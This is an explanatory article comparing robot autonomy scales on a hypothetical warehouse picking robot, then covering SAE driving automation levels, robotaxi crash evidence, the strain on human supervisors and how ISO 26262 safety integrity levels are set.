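SPARC, the European robotics partnership, treated these properties separately in its *Robotics 2020 Multi-Annual Roadmap* (2015), a guide for applicants for EU research funding. The roadmap covers nine abilities, including perception, manipulation and dependability, each with its own levels. SPARC updated it yearly, and Robohub's *Latest release of Multi-Annual Roadmap (MAR) for Horizon 2020 now online* (2016) announced a later version, so a citation of a SPARC level should include the release.

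Decisional autonomy has levels from 0 to 11. A Level 1 robot runs through a sequence that its surroundings do not affect. A Level 2 robot uses basic perception to choose among predefined behaviours. A Level 5 robot uses an internal model of its surroundings to make decisions from moment to moment. A Level 6 robot also puts sub-tasks in order, as when a cleaning robot goes back to areas it missed. A Level 11 robot weighs requests from outside against its own priorities.

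Adaptability is a robot's ability to improve on some measure by changing its behaviour as it gains experience. The roadmap has separate scales from 0 to 4 for adapting parameters, software components and whole tasks. For tasks, a Level 0 robot does not change with experience, and a Level 1 robot recognises that it could do better but changes nothing. A Level 2 robot improves one task, and a Level 3 robot improves several. Level 4 robots share their adaptations with each other.

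The two abilities are easy to confuse, so the roadmap distinguishes adjustment, which changes only the robot's action, from adaptation, which changes its policy. A walking robot that changes its gait when it steps onto a slippery floor has adjusted. If it handles slippery floors differently next month because it has fallen so often, it has adapted.

The roadmap does not count acquiring knowledge as adaptation. When version 2 adds a new shelf to its map, its routes change, but the rules it uses to choose a route stay the same.

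As the roadmap acknowledges, a robot that has only a few decisions to make can more easily reach a high level of decisional autonomy. A high level may therefore partly reflect a narrow job. The roadmap also warns that a single combined rating of cognitive ability is likely to mislead.

### The picking robot on all the scales

The ratings below cover travelling and picking but not the protective stop, which all four versions share. They assume a warehouse with mixed stock, where an unfamiliar carton or a stray pallet occasionally turns up and an operator is on call. The maker trained version 3 on recordings of people. The IR-L ratings are based on the control method and leave out social understanding.

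| Scale | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kolhar's control levels (0–4) | No level: it has no live operator and has learned nothing | No level: programmers wrote its rules | 1: it imitates recorded demonstrations | 4: it optimises its cycle time through its own picks |
| Kugele and colleagues (A0–A3) | A1: somebody has to clear a blocked aisle | A1: it asks about unfamiliar cartons | A1: it goes on needing occasional help | A2 if its calls for help stop for good, otherwise A1 |
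| Long and colleagues (IR-L0–IR-L4) | IR-L0: it follows a fixed path | IR-L2: it uses a map and plans its path | IR-L3: deep learning controls its movements | IR-L3: deep learning controls its movements, and it optimises its policy |
| SPARC decisional autonomy (0–11) | 1: its surroundings do not affect its sequence | 5: it decides from moment to moment with a map | 5: it makes the same kinds of decision by a learned policy | 5: it makes the same kinds of decision by a changing policy |
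| SPARC task adaptability (0–4) | 0: experience changes nothing | 0: new map entries are knowledge, not adaptation | 0: the maker froze the policy | 2: it improves one task, picking, on one measure |

Several of these ratings are debatable. Version 1 would be at Level 2 for decisional autonomy if stopping counted as a decision, because the robot would then be choosing between going and stopping. Version 2 might rate a 6 if it reorders its picks when an aisle is blocked. Version 4 would be at Kolhar's Level 3 if it learned mainly by labelling its own grasps as good or bad, though many real systems would combine this with reinforcement learning.

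The larger disagreements arise because the scales measure different things, not because some cases are borderline. Between versions 2 and 3, the robot moves up a level on the IR-L scale, but both SPARC ratings stay the same. The IR-L levels depend partly on the technology inside the robot, whereas decisional autonomy depends on the decisions the robot makes. An assessor needs to know about both the technology and the decisions.

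Between versions 3 and 4, the IR-L level and the decisional autonomy level stay the same, but Kolhar's level rises by three and task adaptability rises from 0 to 2. This difference determines whether last month's test results still apply to the robot, and a buyer who knew only that both robots were "IR-L3" would miss it.

A rating can also change without any change to the robot. If each version worked in a closed aisle where every carton was familiar, every position was fixed and no pallet was misplaced, nobody would need to intervene. All four would then be A3, including version 1, which cannot choose a route. Their Kolhar levels would stay the same. But version 3 would arguably rise from Kolhar's Level 1 to Level 4 if the maker had trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator instead of by imitation, even though the delivered robot's policy would be fixed in both cases.

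### Whether learning belongs at the top

The best argument for putting learning at the top is that the world is too varied for written rules. Kugele and colleagues think the need for learning grows as a system's surroundings become broader and less predictable. In *How autonomous are today's industrial systems?*, Wiese, who works for the automation company ABB, describes the aim in industry as removing human intervention by applying more and more machine learning. He expects self-optimisation to replace calibration.

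This forecast is reasonable for open environments. Nobody can write a grasping rule for every object a household might contain, and a robot that cannot learn from its mistakes may keep calling for help with the same problem. But the forecast is about how engineers will reduce human involvement. It doesn't show that a robot that learns needs less supervision than one that does not, and the learning can take place before delivery.

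A scale for field robots by Girish Chowdhary, Chinmay Soman and Katherine Driggs-Campbell leaves some robots unclassified because its top level requires learning. No-Till Farmer reports that Levels 1 to 4 depend on how long the robot can work between human interventions, which is typically five minutes at Level 1, about an hour at Level 2, up to 8 hours at Level 3 and up to 3 days at Level 4. Level 5 robots work for more than 3 days between interventions and also learn from experience and from each other. A weeding robot that follows written rules and needs help once a week fits no level, because it works too long without help for Level 4 and lacks the learning that Level 5 requires. The three researchers wanted to keep their levels separate from technical specifications, but requiring learning at Level 5 goes against that aim.

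The scale in *ARYA* (2026), which describes an AI architecture, has a similar break. From A1 to A5, the person's role shrinks from operator to supervisor, and A6 adds a system that modifies itself under formal verification. A system that only proposes actions, which is A2 on that scale, could also modify itself between proposals, and its level would not show this.

A remote-controlled robot can also learn. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review, calls teleoperation a relatively important source of data for imitation learning. Collecting data is not itself learning, but the maker of a remote-controlled arm could retrain its steering assistance every night on that day's recordings. The arm would then rate near the bottom of any autonomy scale based on human involvement, even though its behaviour would change from one day to the next.

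Learning does not always justify more independence. In *Competent in use*, Beyerer and colleagues study self-learning systems for places such as the deep sea and disaster areas. They want such a system to check continuously whether it is competent for its current task, because its competence can change during use, for example when conditions change. Whenever it is not competent, humans should take more control, up to full remote control. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, reverses the usual order by setting a lower maximum autonomy level for robots that learn on site than for those that do not.

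### Training method and change in service

A training method is how the behaviour came about. Change in service is what happens to it after release. Any common training method can go with either a fixed or a changing policy:

| Origin of the behaviour | Fixed after release | Changes in service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programmers wrote rules | Version 2 | Version 2 with a motor controller that retunes itself |
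| The robot imitated people | Version 3 | Version 3, if it also learned from operators' corrections on site |
| The robot learned by reinforcement learning | A policy that the maker trained in a simulator and froze | Version 4 once it starts work |

A self-tuning controller is easy to overlook because people don't usually call it AI. Robots commonly use a PID controller, a standard feedback formula that corrects an error according to its size, its history and how fast it is changing. The SPARC roadmap gives the example of a controller that changes one of its own constants when the arm starts to oscillate, and rates this as Level 2 parameter adaptation. In this respect, a robot with such a controller and no machine learning changes more in service than a robot whose neural network stays fixed.

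How much a learned change matters depends on which function it affects and how large it can be. A controller that can adjust one constant within a narrow range is a much smaller concern than a policy that can produce new movements. The word "learning" does not distinguish between these cases, or between learning before and after release.

Grading schemes often leave the same ambiguity about whether a robot's policy stays fixed after delivery. The China Institute of Electronics published a five-level standard for humanoid intelligence with four dimensions, one of which is "decision-making and learning". According to China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025), this dimension covers planning and decisions by methods such as large-scale models, reinforcement learning and imitation learning. All of these methods can produce a policy, but an assessor can't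 tell from the method whether the policy stays fixed. Shanghai's guidelines grade the humanoid from L1 to L4 and its embodied intelligence separately from G1 to G5, as Tongji University's *How Pudong Can Further Strengthen the Standardized Layout of Humanoid Robots* explains. This helps when a maker puts new software into an old body. But the G levels rank intelligence, model capability and the type of data, so an assessor would still have to ask about changes after delivery.

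### Common rating errors

Even a well-designed scale gives a bad result if someone rates the wrong thing, and one common mistake is to rate the robot's best demonstration. Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) points out that footage of humanoids is usually real but seldom shows what the robot can do on an ordinary day without help. A short video can be misleading. If a robot succeeds at half its grasps, and each attempt is independent, it will complete five in a row about once in 32 tries, which a film crew could record in an afternoon.

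Success rates over many attempts are much better evidence than a video of five successes. China's first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027, set minimum figures for several abilities. A robot must grasp rigid objects with one arm at least 90 per cent of the time, and soft or fragile ones at least 85 per cent, as Beijing Daily reported in *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which led the drafting of the part on motion control, calls the figures a floor, not a ceiling. The floor is low for a warehouse, where a robot that only just met the 90 per cent requirement would fail about 60 times in a shift of 600 picks.

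Another mistake is to rate a robot by its marketing. Kugele and colleagues complain that even research papers often call drones autonomous when a user controls the whole flight. Words like "self-learning" can also mislead. The maker of version 3 could truthfully advertise that it "learned from thousands of hours of human skill", and a buyer might think it improves on site. Buyers often have little other information. Kolhar notes that anyone can buy a $14,000 humanoid that has no safety certificate and has not been through a standard test. In August 2026, the Chinese government proposed standard methods for grading humanoid capabilities, according to RTHK's *China moots at least 100 standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

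People also tend to rate a whole robot by its most advanced part. Version 3 uses a learned policy for grasping and motion, but a conventional laser scanner triggers its protective stop. An assessor who classifies the robot as "deep learning" might demand evidence about neural networks for the protective stop, which does not use them. Overlooking learned software in a safety function is more dangerous. If a later version used learned software to detect people, the label would not reveal the change, because the robot was already classified as "deep learning".

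Kugele and colleagues also rate individual functions. They draw firm conclusions about a whole system in only two cases: it is autonomous if all its functions are, and not autonomous if none are. Nearly every robot an assessor is likely to meet has some functions that are autonomous and some that are not.

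## Assigning a driving automation level to a car

A modern car combines functions with different degrees of autonomy. It may keep its distance from the car in front, steer within its lane on a motorway and park itself, while leaving the rest to the driver. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016, therefore assigns levels to individual features rather than to the car. A single car can offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam system and Level 4 valet parking. It operates at Level 0 when all of them are switched off.

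SAE published the first edition in January 2014. It took most of the levels from a scheme that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) had published the year before, and added Level 5. SAE International's April 2021 edition is still current. A standards shop listed it as the latest in March 2026, and in September the British catalogue marked the equivalent international text, ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review. A successor has been in preparation since August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of the German standards body DIN.

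Anyone who cites a level should name the edition, because the definitions can change. Under earlier editions, for example, a vehicle meant only for driverless operation had to be Level 4 or 5. Since 2021 it can also be Level 3, if a person at a remote site is ready to take over.

### The questions and the levels they produce

SAE defines the dynamic driving task as steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens there. The task excludes choosing a destination and deciding when to travel. A feature's level depends on how much of this task it performs, who provides the fallback, and whether its operating conditions are limited. An assessor can work through five questions, stopping when an answer settles the level.

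1. Does the feature steer or control speed on a sustained basis? If it does neither, the car is at Level 0. Automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control don't count, because they act only for a moment when a crash threatens. A car full of such systems is still at Level 0, however many crashes they prevent.
2. Does it steer and control speed at the same time? If it does only one of them, it is Level 1.
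3. Who watches the road? If the driver has to, it is Level 2.
4. Who is the fallback? If a person has to take over when the system asks, it is Level 3.
5. Are the operating conditions limited? If they are, it is Level 4. If not, it is Level 5.

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Operating conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
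| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional | System | System | Person who takes over on request | Limited |
| 4 | High | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The third question matters most to the person in the driver's seat. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, summarizes it well: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

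The answer to the fourth question depends on whether the system can always provide the fallback. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition without help, for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder and switching on the hazard lights. In an interview that SAE International published in 2021, Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, described a feature that pulls over when there is a shoulder but cannot on a bridge without one. That feature is Level 3 because it sometimes needs a person. A Level 3 car may also stop in its lane if the person does not respond. SAE regards this as a last resort, not a fallback, so being able to do it doesn't raise the car to Level 4.

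"Unlimited" at Level 5 means that the car can drive itself anywhere in its region that a typically skilled person could drive. It may still pull over and wait during a white-out snowstorm. It is also still Level 5 if the law confines it to the United States, because that limit doesn't come from the technology.

"Limited" covers operating conditions ranging from an enclosed airport track to open roads in bad weather. SAE notes that even a Level 3 system for those roads is technically much harder to build than a Level 4 system for the track. SAE therefore wants people to state the operating conditions along with the level, and calls the combination a usage specification.

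### Four cases

A feature that only keeps the car in the middle of its lane while the driver watches the road is Level 1. If adaptive cruise control is also on, the combination is Level 2. Whether the driver's hands are on the wheel does not affect the level. General Motors' Super Cruise is hands-free but Level 2 because, as Wendling explained, it does not guarantee a warning every time something goes wrong. The driver therefore has to keep watching, and a camera checks that they do.

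Similar feature names can lead to the wrong level being assigned. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a review of driving automation scales, gives lane keeping assistance as an example of Level 1, although SAE excludes it by name because it intervenes only momentarily. The review describes a system that keeps the car centred, which suggests that the intended feature is lane centring.

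A traffic-jam system is Level 3 if it does all the driving in slow motorway traffic and alerts the driver to take over when the traffic clears. If the driver has fallen asleep by then, the system is still Level 3 and the driver is still the fallback, because the level depends on the role the driver is supposed to have.

A robotaxi in a limited area is normally Level 4, but its level can change depending on how remote staff help it. Wendling gives the example of a robotaxi stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If someone in the control centre steers it past with a joystick, they are driving it remotely and the robotaxi is Level 3. If they send it an instruction and it makes the manoeuvre itself, they are giving remote assistance and it is Level 4. J3016 covers only road vehicles, but the distinction is also useful for the picking robot.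 An operator who chooses a grasp for version 2 of the robot is assisting it, while one who moves the gripper with a joystick is driving it.

The last case is a prototype robotaxi with a test driver. It is Level 4 because its maker is designing it to be Level 4. The test driver supervises it and has to be ready to intervene at any moment, but SAE explicitly rejects the idea that this makes it Level 2.

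### Design intent

SAE lets the manufacturer assign the level because it thinks no set of tests could conclusively establish how the feature and the person are meant to share the work. A Level 5 feature would not automatically drop to Level 4 if it encountered a road it could not handle.

Two cars could therefore drive identically and have different levels. Rivian is preparing a system that will drive from point to point on any well-marked street, which it will offer at Level 2, with a supervising driver. A robotaxi developer could test much the same behaviour as a Level 4 prototype, also with a supervising driver. An assessor would need similar evidence for both cars that the driver notices errors and can correct them in time. The safety case for the prototype has to rely on the test driver, even though Level 4 implies that nobody needs to supervise.

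The level also doesn't measure how well a feature drives. Under SAE's definitions, a feature that sometimes needs a remote person as its fallback is not Level 4, but it isn't necessarily unsafe. None of the five questions is about learning either, so a Level 4 robotaxi could run software like that of version 2, 3 or 4 of the picking robot.

Assessors can evaluate performance more directly by using behavioural competencies, which are abilities demonstrated in stated operating conditions with results that an observer can measure. One example might be giving way to a pedestrian on an unlit street. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) classifies such competencies for automated driving and presents them as a layer of evidence that safety cases need alongside J3016's vocabulary.

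SAE's levels are ordinal as a measure of how much of the driving the system does. Each step up gives the system more of the work or removes a limit on where it can do it, and SAE itself describes a "step-wise progression through the levels". SAE nevertheless calls the levels nominal, meaning that they have no order, and rejects fractions such as Level 2.5. It is right that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2 or 3, and the definitions do not rank the levels by safety either.

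### Whether risk rises with the level

Crash data exist for only some of the levels, so they cannot show how risk changes across all of them. Some people assume that risk rises with the level because nobody is there to catch the system's mistakes at higher levels, while others assume that it falls. *Applying MambaAttention, TabPFN, and TabTransformers to Classify SAE Automation Levels in Crashes* (2025), for example, supports the idea that higher levels bring fewer crashes by citing a simulation in which Level 4 driving reduced hazardous conflicts by more than 90 per cent. The simulation result is only indirect evidence about crashes, because it counts simulated conflicts.

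The best evidence about Level 4 is in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. It reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

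*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) had to make two very different sets of records comparable. Until 2025, US rules required companies to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that cause an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, and they often don't report those either. About half of all crashes are never reported to the police.

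The researchers took the companies' reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash occurred. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the 736 remaining crashes. They counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, for example, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. About 22 per cent qualified. Waymo cars were involved in 89 of these crashes and were driverless in 64 of them.

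Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count, but only a very large error would reverse it. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes in 50 million miles, more than three times the 64 the researchers counted. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent than for human drivers. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) describes a separate analysis by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, who found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over nearly 100 million miles. The two figures are close, though Slotkin used data that Waymo itself released.

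The reduction also varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, although Waymo had driven relatively little there. An assessor approving a robotaxi for a fifth city therefore cannot assume the average reduction of 68 per cent.

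The human drivers in the comparison are also average, as Electrek stresses, and some were drunk, tired or distracted, so an alert and sober driver would be harder to beat. The human mileage is regional, so the mix of roads and times of day may differ from Waymo's. Waymo presumably changed its software many times in the four years, in which case the 68 per cent describes a series of versions and not the one now on the road.

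The rate covers only one company, which is the most important limit for anyone comparing levels. Cruise, whose robotaxis were also Level 4, had 50 police-reportable crashes in the same data, but nobody can calculate a comparable rate for it because companies do not have to disclose their mileage and only Waymo did. Tesla's robotaxis started too late for the study and had driven only 380,000 miles unsupervised by July 2026, according to Electrek. At the human rate, that distance would produce one or two reportable crashes, so even a record with no reportable crashes would be weak evidence of their safety. The study shows that a Level 4 system can be much safer than the average driver, but not that Level 4 systems in general are.

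IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* had earlier suggested that better perception and freedom from drowsiness or drink would prevent only about a third of crashes, and that makers would have to program cars to put safety first to avoid the rest. Waymo's reduction is about twice as large. Cautious driving decisions probably explain part of the difference, and they depend on Waymo's software, which the automation level does not specify.

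There is no comparable evidence for Levels 3 and 5. IIHS describes cars with Level 3 systems as very rare, and Level 5 cars do not exist. Level 2 systems are common, but the Waymo study does not cover them. A fair comparison would set crashes per mile with the system on against crashes per mile in ordinary driving on similar roads. Motorways are safer per mile than city streets, so a system that people mostly use on motorways would look safe even if it had no effect.

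### Why the middle levels strain the supervisor

Most of what researchers know about Level 2 is how people behave when they supervise it. IIHS warns that people's attention fades because supervising is monotonous, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. It raised similar concerns in 2018, when it reported on track and road tests of Level 2 systems and on a fatal Tesla Model X crash that March.

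*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) pooled 18 experiments on people working with automation. With more automation, people performed better as long as it worked, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse when it failed. These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. A Level 2 system goes further still, since it both selects and carries out steering and braking while the person only watches. However, the experiments covered many kinds of work, so they show a general tendency but don't measure the size of the effect for drivers.

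Rare errors make it harder for a driver to keep watching the system. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, which summarises a New York Times report from September 2026, quotes Guy Mangiamele of the testing firm AMCI on Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system. Mangiamele expects it to make an error eventually, perhaps after 500 or 1,000 miles. At that rate, someone who commutes 20 miles a day would see one error every 25 to 50 days of driving, and the uneventful days in between would make watching seem less necessary.

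Carscoops also reports the argument that these systems can become more dangerous as they improve. Whether that is true depends on two quantities:

crashes per mile = e × m

where e is the number of dangerous errors per mile and m is the share of them that the driver fails to correct. Suppose that a system makes one such error every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one in 1,000 of them. The result is one crash per million miles. An improved version makes an error only every 10,000 miles, but the driver now pays less attention. If the driver misses one error in 200, crashes fall by half. If the driver misses one in 50, they double. These numbers are invented, and nobody in the Carscoops article offers real ones. The argument is plausible, but it holds only if attention declines faster than the system improves.

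Drivers can also lose track of whether automation is switched on. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Full Self-Driving for years before a crash in 2026 that left him with broken bones and a concussion. He told reporters that he had wrongly assumed the system was engaged when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car was apparently at Level 0 while he behaved as if it were at Level 4. Better automation would not have prevented the crash while switched off, but a clearer display might have.

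Some people use Level 2 systems because they have difficulty driving. Carscoops mentions a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night and credits the car, quite possibly rightly, with preventing her from hitting a pedestrian. A driver who cannot see a pedestrian in the dark also cannot notice that the car has missed one, so she is least able to act as the fallback when she relies on the system most. Car engineers consider the driver's chance of avoiding harm when they set an ASIL, so overestimating the driver's ability to supervise can also make the required integrity level too low.

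At Level 3, the person no longer has to watch the road but has to take over driving when the system asks. They may have been looking at something else for half an hour, and then need to work out where the other cars are, how fast they are moving and why the system has asked for help. SAE requires the system to ask early enough for the person to respond appropriately. Wendling goes further, arguing that handing over in an emergency makes no sense, so a Level 3 system has to deal with every time-critical situation itself. That makes a Level 3 system nearly as hard to build as a Level 4 one, and its safety case still has to account for the person.

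The person also has to notice some failures without a request, such as a broken suspension, which the system may not detect. It is unclear how much else they may do. In Popular Science's *The 6 terms you need to know to understand self-driving cars*, Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, says that a Level 3 driver cannot nap or watch a video, and that J3016 does not define Level 3 as "eyes off road". Wendling says that Levels 3 and above free the person to do other things. J3016 partly supports both views. It rules out sleep and does not require supervision, but an assessor must decide whether someone absorbed in a film would still notice a broken suspension.

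J3016 also gives little guidance on how the system and the person should communicate. *Toward AI standardization* (2025) points out that the SAE levels specify who is mainly responsible for control but not how the system and the person interact from moment to moment. The level can change several times on one trip, for example from Level 3 on the motorway to manual driving in town, and people who are unsure which level applies can come to trust the car too much or too little.

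Passengers at Level 4 do not have this burden and may sleep. At Level 1 the driver still has a task, either steering or controlling the speed. The human contribution to risk may therefore be greatest at Levels 2 and 3. This pattern fits the evidence on supervision, but confirming it would require crash rates for all the levels under similar conditions.

### Proposals to replace the levels

According to Koopman (2021), the SAE levels are arguably the wrong description for anyone except the engineers who design the systems. In *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (Streetsblog, 2021), he calls them "hopeless for general public education", because even technologists and regulators keep misunderstanding them and more teaching has not helped. In *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021), he proposes four modes for public discussion,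 based on the user's responsibilities: driver assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation and vehicle testing. Classifying a prototype robotaxi as vehicle testing would make it obvious that it relies on its test driver, while the label "Level 4" hides this. Engineers could keep using the SAE levels.

Other critics object to the direction that the numbering implies. Stayton and Stilgoe argue in Technology and Society that a scheme is a poor roadmap if it points one way without addressing whether the destination is desirable. According to a review by Kim and colleagues, Stayton and Stilgoe also think the scheme implies that more automation is always better and that machines simply take over human tasks one by one. The review also cites Steckhan and colleagues, who argue that the levels leave little room for shared control, in which the driver and the system steer together and sense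 each other's forces through the wheel.

SAE replies that J3016 is descriptive. It classifies features and sets no requirements, and any legal consequences of a level come from the laws that use it. Wendling calls J3016 a convention that "could be other than it is" but is at least complete and consistent, and says that critics could not have the argument without its vocabulary. SAE has a good reply to the criticism that the levels are a bad roadmap, since it never offered them as one.

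Critics also say that the SAE levels confuse people. Wendling says that J3016 is an engineering standard and "not really aimed at the general public", but its own guiding principles include being useful in "law, media, and public discourse". Some carmakers exploit the numbers by advertising hands-free systems as "Level 2+", which suggests something close to Level 3 although the driver has to watch just as carefully as at Level 2. Wendling insists that no such level exists, but SAE cannot stop anyone from using the term.

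However, the names of driving systems probably confuse the public more than the levels do, and new levels would not change those names. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92 per cent of European consumers believed that they could already buy a self-driving car, when not even a Level 3 car was on sale in Europe. They also cite research in which drivers felt less responsible when a system's name contained "auto" instead of "assist", and a count that found the word "pilot" in the names of Level 2 functions in four out of ten cars.

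The proposed replacements also have problems, especially with Level 3. BASt, which published the original German levels, now recommends three modes to the public: assisted, automated and autonomous. The automated mode is for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. The European research project MEDIATOR put Levels 3 and 4 into one category, so a traveller could not tell from the category whether it is safe to fall asleep. Kim and colleagues suggest manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. A traffic-jam system does not fit these categories well either, because nobody supervises it but somebody has to be ready to take over. Kim and colleagues also report that a study by Seppelt and colleagues tested other names for the levels and found no best term for Levels 2, 3 or 4.

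Kim and colleagues admit that a clearly better scheme is hard to find. Their evidence comes mainly from a three-hour workshop with seven European experts, which is enough to collect complaints but not to show how common they are. They also checked the owner's manuals of six Level 2 systems and found that the makers used their own product names instead of the SAE levels. Similarly, the workshop participants thought that policymakers start with the levels but turn to specific features and requirements when they write rules.

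Their main recommendation is to describe what the system can do, and where, separately from what the person has to do. SAE accepts that the roles and the operating conditions are independent and says it combined them for simplicity. An assessor can undo much of that simplification without a new standard by writing out the usage specification and adding the person's duties. For the traffic-jam system, it might read "Level 3, on motorways below 60 kilometres per hour, in daylight, with a driver who is awake, in the seat and able to take over within ten seconds". The maker would have to test the last part, about the driver, on people.

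## Setting how reliable each safety function must be

Even with the person's duties added, a usage specification does not determine how reliable each safety function must be. That depends on the function's safety criticality. Car and machinery engineers rate criticality in similar ways, by the severity of the possible harm, exposure to the hazard and the chance of avoiding harm. Neither method uses the autonomy level as an input.

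Functions and components differ in how critical they are, so one robot usually has parts with very different requirements. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous environments, advises developers to analyse how critical each component is and to use their strongest verification methods on the most critical ones. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, give the example of a parcel robot that travels on pavements. Finding the edge of the pavement is a safety-critical function because the robot may drive into traffic if it misjudges the edge. The robot may also adapt its voice control to the local accent, but this change to its own behaviour probably could not hurt anyone.

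### How car engineers determine an ASIL

The main standard for this work in cars is ISO 26262, which ISO adapted from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers list the ways in which a function could go wrong and imagine each failure in a range of driving situations. They then rate each combination for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C), using these classes:

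| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or death | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
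| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. It does not include how likely the fault is, because the ASIL sets how unlikely the fault must be. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator, describes controllability as covering the timely reactions of anyone involved, including passengers and people near the car. In practice, engineers mostly consider the driver.

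A table in the standard converts the three classes into an ASIL. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut, which is to add up the class numbers:

S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A

A lower sum gives QM ("quality management"), which means the maker's ordinary quality processes are enough. The shortcut reproduces the standard's table for all 36 combinations of the classes above 0. The sum is only a way to remember a table that a committee agreed on; adding ordinal numbers would be a poor way to measure risk. ASIL D is rare, since only S3, E4 and C3 together add up to 10.

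A hazard that could kill someone can still get QM, for example with S3, E1 and C1. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, stress that this is because the situation is rarer or easier to control, not because the injury is less severe. They rated each lane-centring hazard in 48 situations, which differed in speed, type of road, whether the driver was manoeuvring and whether pedestrians were present, and used the worst result as the hazard's ASIL.

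*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives approximate failure rates for the grades: one failure in 100 million hours for ASIL D, one in 10 million for B and C, and one in a million for A. Its examples of ASIL D hazards include an airbag that goes off by mistake and some cases of a car steering itself. A brake-light outage is ASIL B, and losing the rear lights on both sides is ASIL A. The grade applies to the function, so its parts can have lower grades. Engineers can, for example, meet ASIL D with two ASIL B components if they are independent enough that one fault does not disable both.

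### Losing automated braking on a motorway

Suppose a car's automation is designed to brake for slower traffic. As the car approaches a queue on a motorway at 110 kilometres per hour, the automation fails to brake and gives no warning. The brakes and the pedal still work.

The crash could kill people, so the severity is S3. Becker and colleagues use E4 for situations that take up more than a tenth of the car's operating time, as motorway traffic does for many cars. A driver who is watching the road can press the pedal, so the engineers might judge the failure normally controllable, or C2. If there is no driver, the engineers would use C3.

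| | Driver able to intervene | No driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E4 | E4 |
| Controllability | C2 | C3 |
| Sum | 9 | 10 |
| Result | ASIL C | ASIL D |

The fault, the road and the possible injuries are the same in both columns. The automation level affects the calculation only through controllability. Makers can lower the other two ratings by restricting where the car drives. Limiting it to slow streets may reduce severity, and Lohn suggests that keeping automated vehicles to sunny, dry places reduces exposure. But a maker could apply the same limits to a feature at any level.

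C2 is a judgement, and another team might think an attentive driver could easily brake in time. They would then choose C1 and get ASIL B. The ASIL also depends on what has failed. When Brewer and colleagues assessed ordinary hydraulic brakes, they rated a complete loss of braking ASIL D even with a fully attentive driver, because pressing the pedal no longer helps.

The SAE level does not settle controllability either. Becker and colleagues rated lane centring at every level from 1 to 5, and at Level 2 they did so twice, once for a driver who is paying attention and once for a driver who is not. Some of their results were:

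| Hazard | Level 1 | Level 2, attentive driver | Level 2, inattentive driver | Levels 3 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The system steers too little and the car drifts out of its lane | B | B | D | D |
| The system switches off unexpectedly | B | B | D | D |
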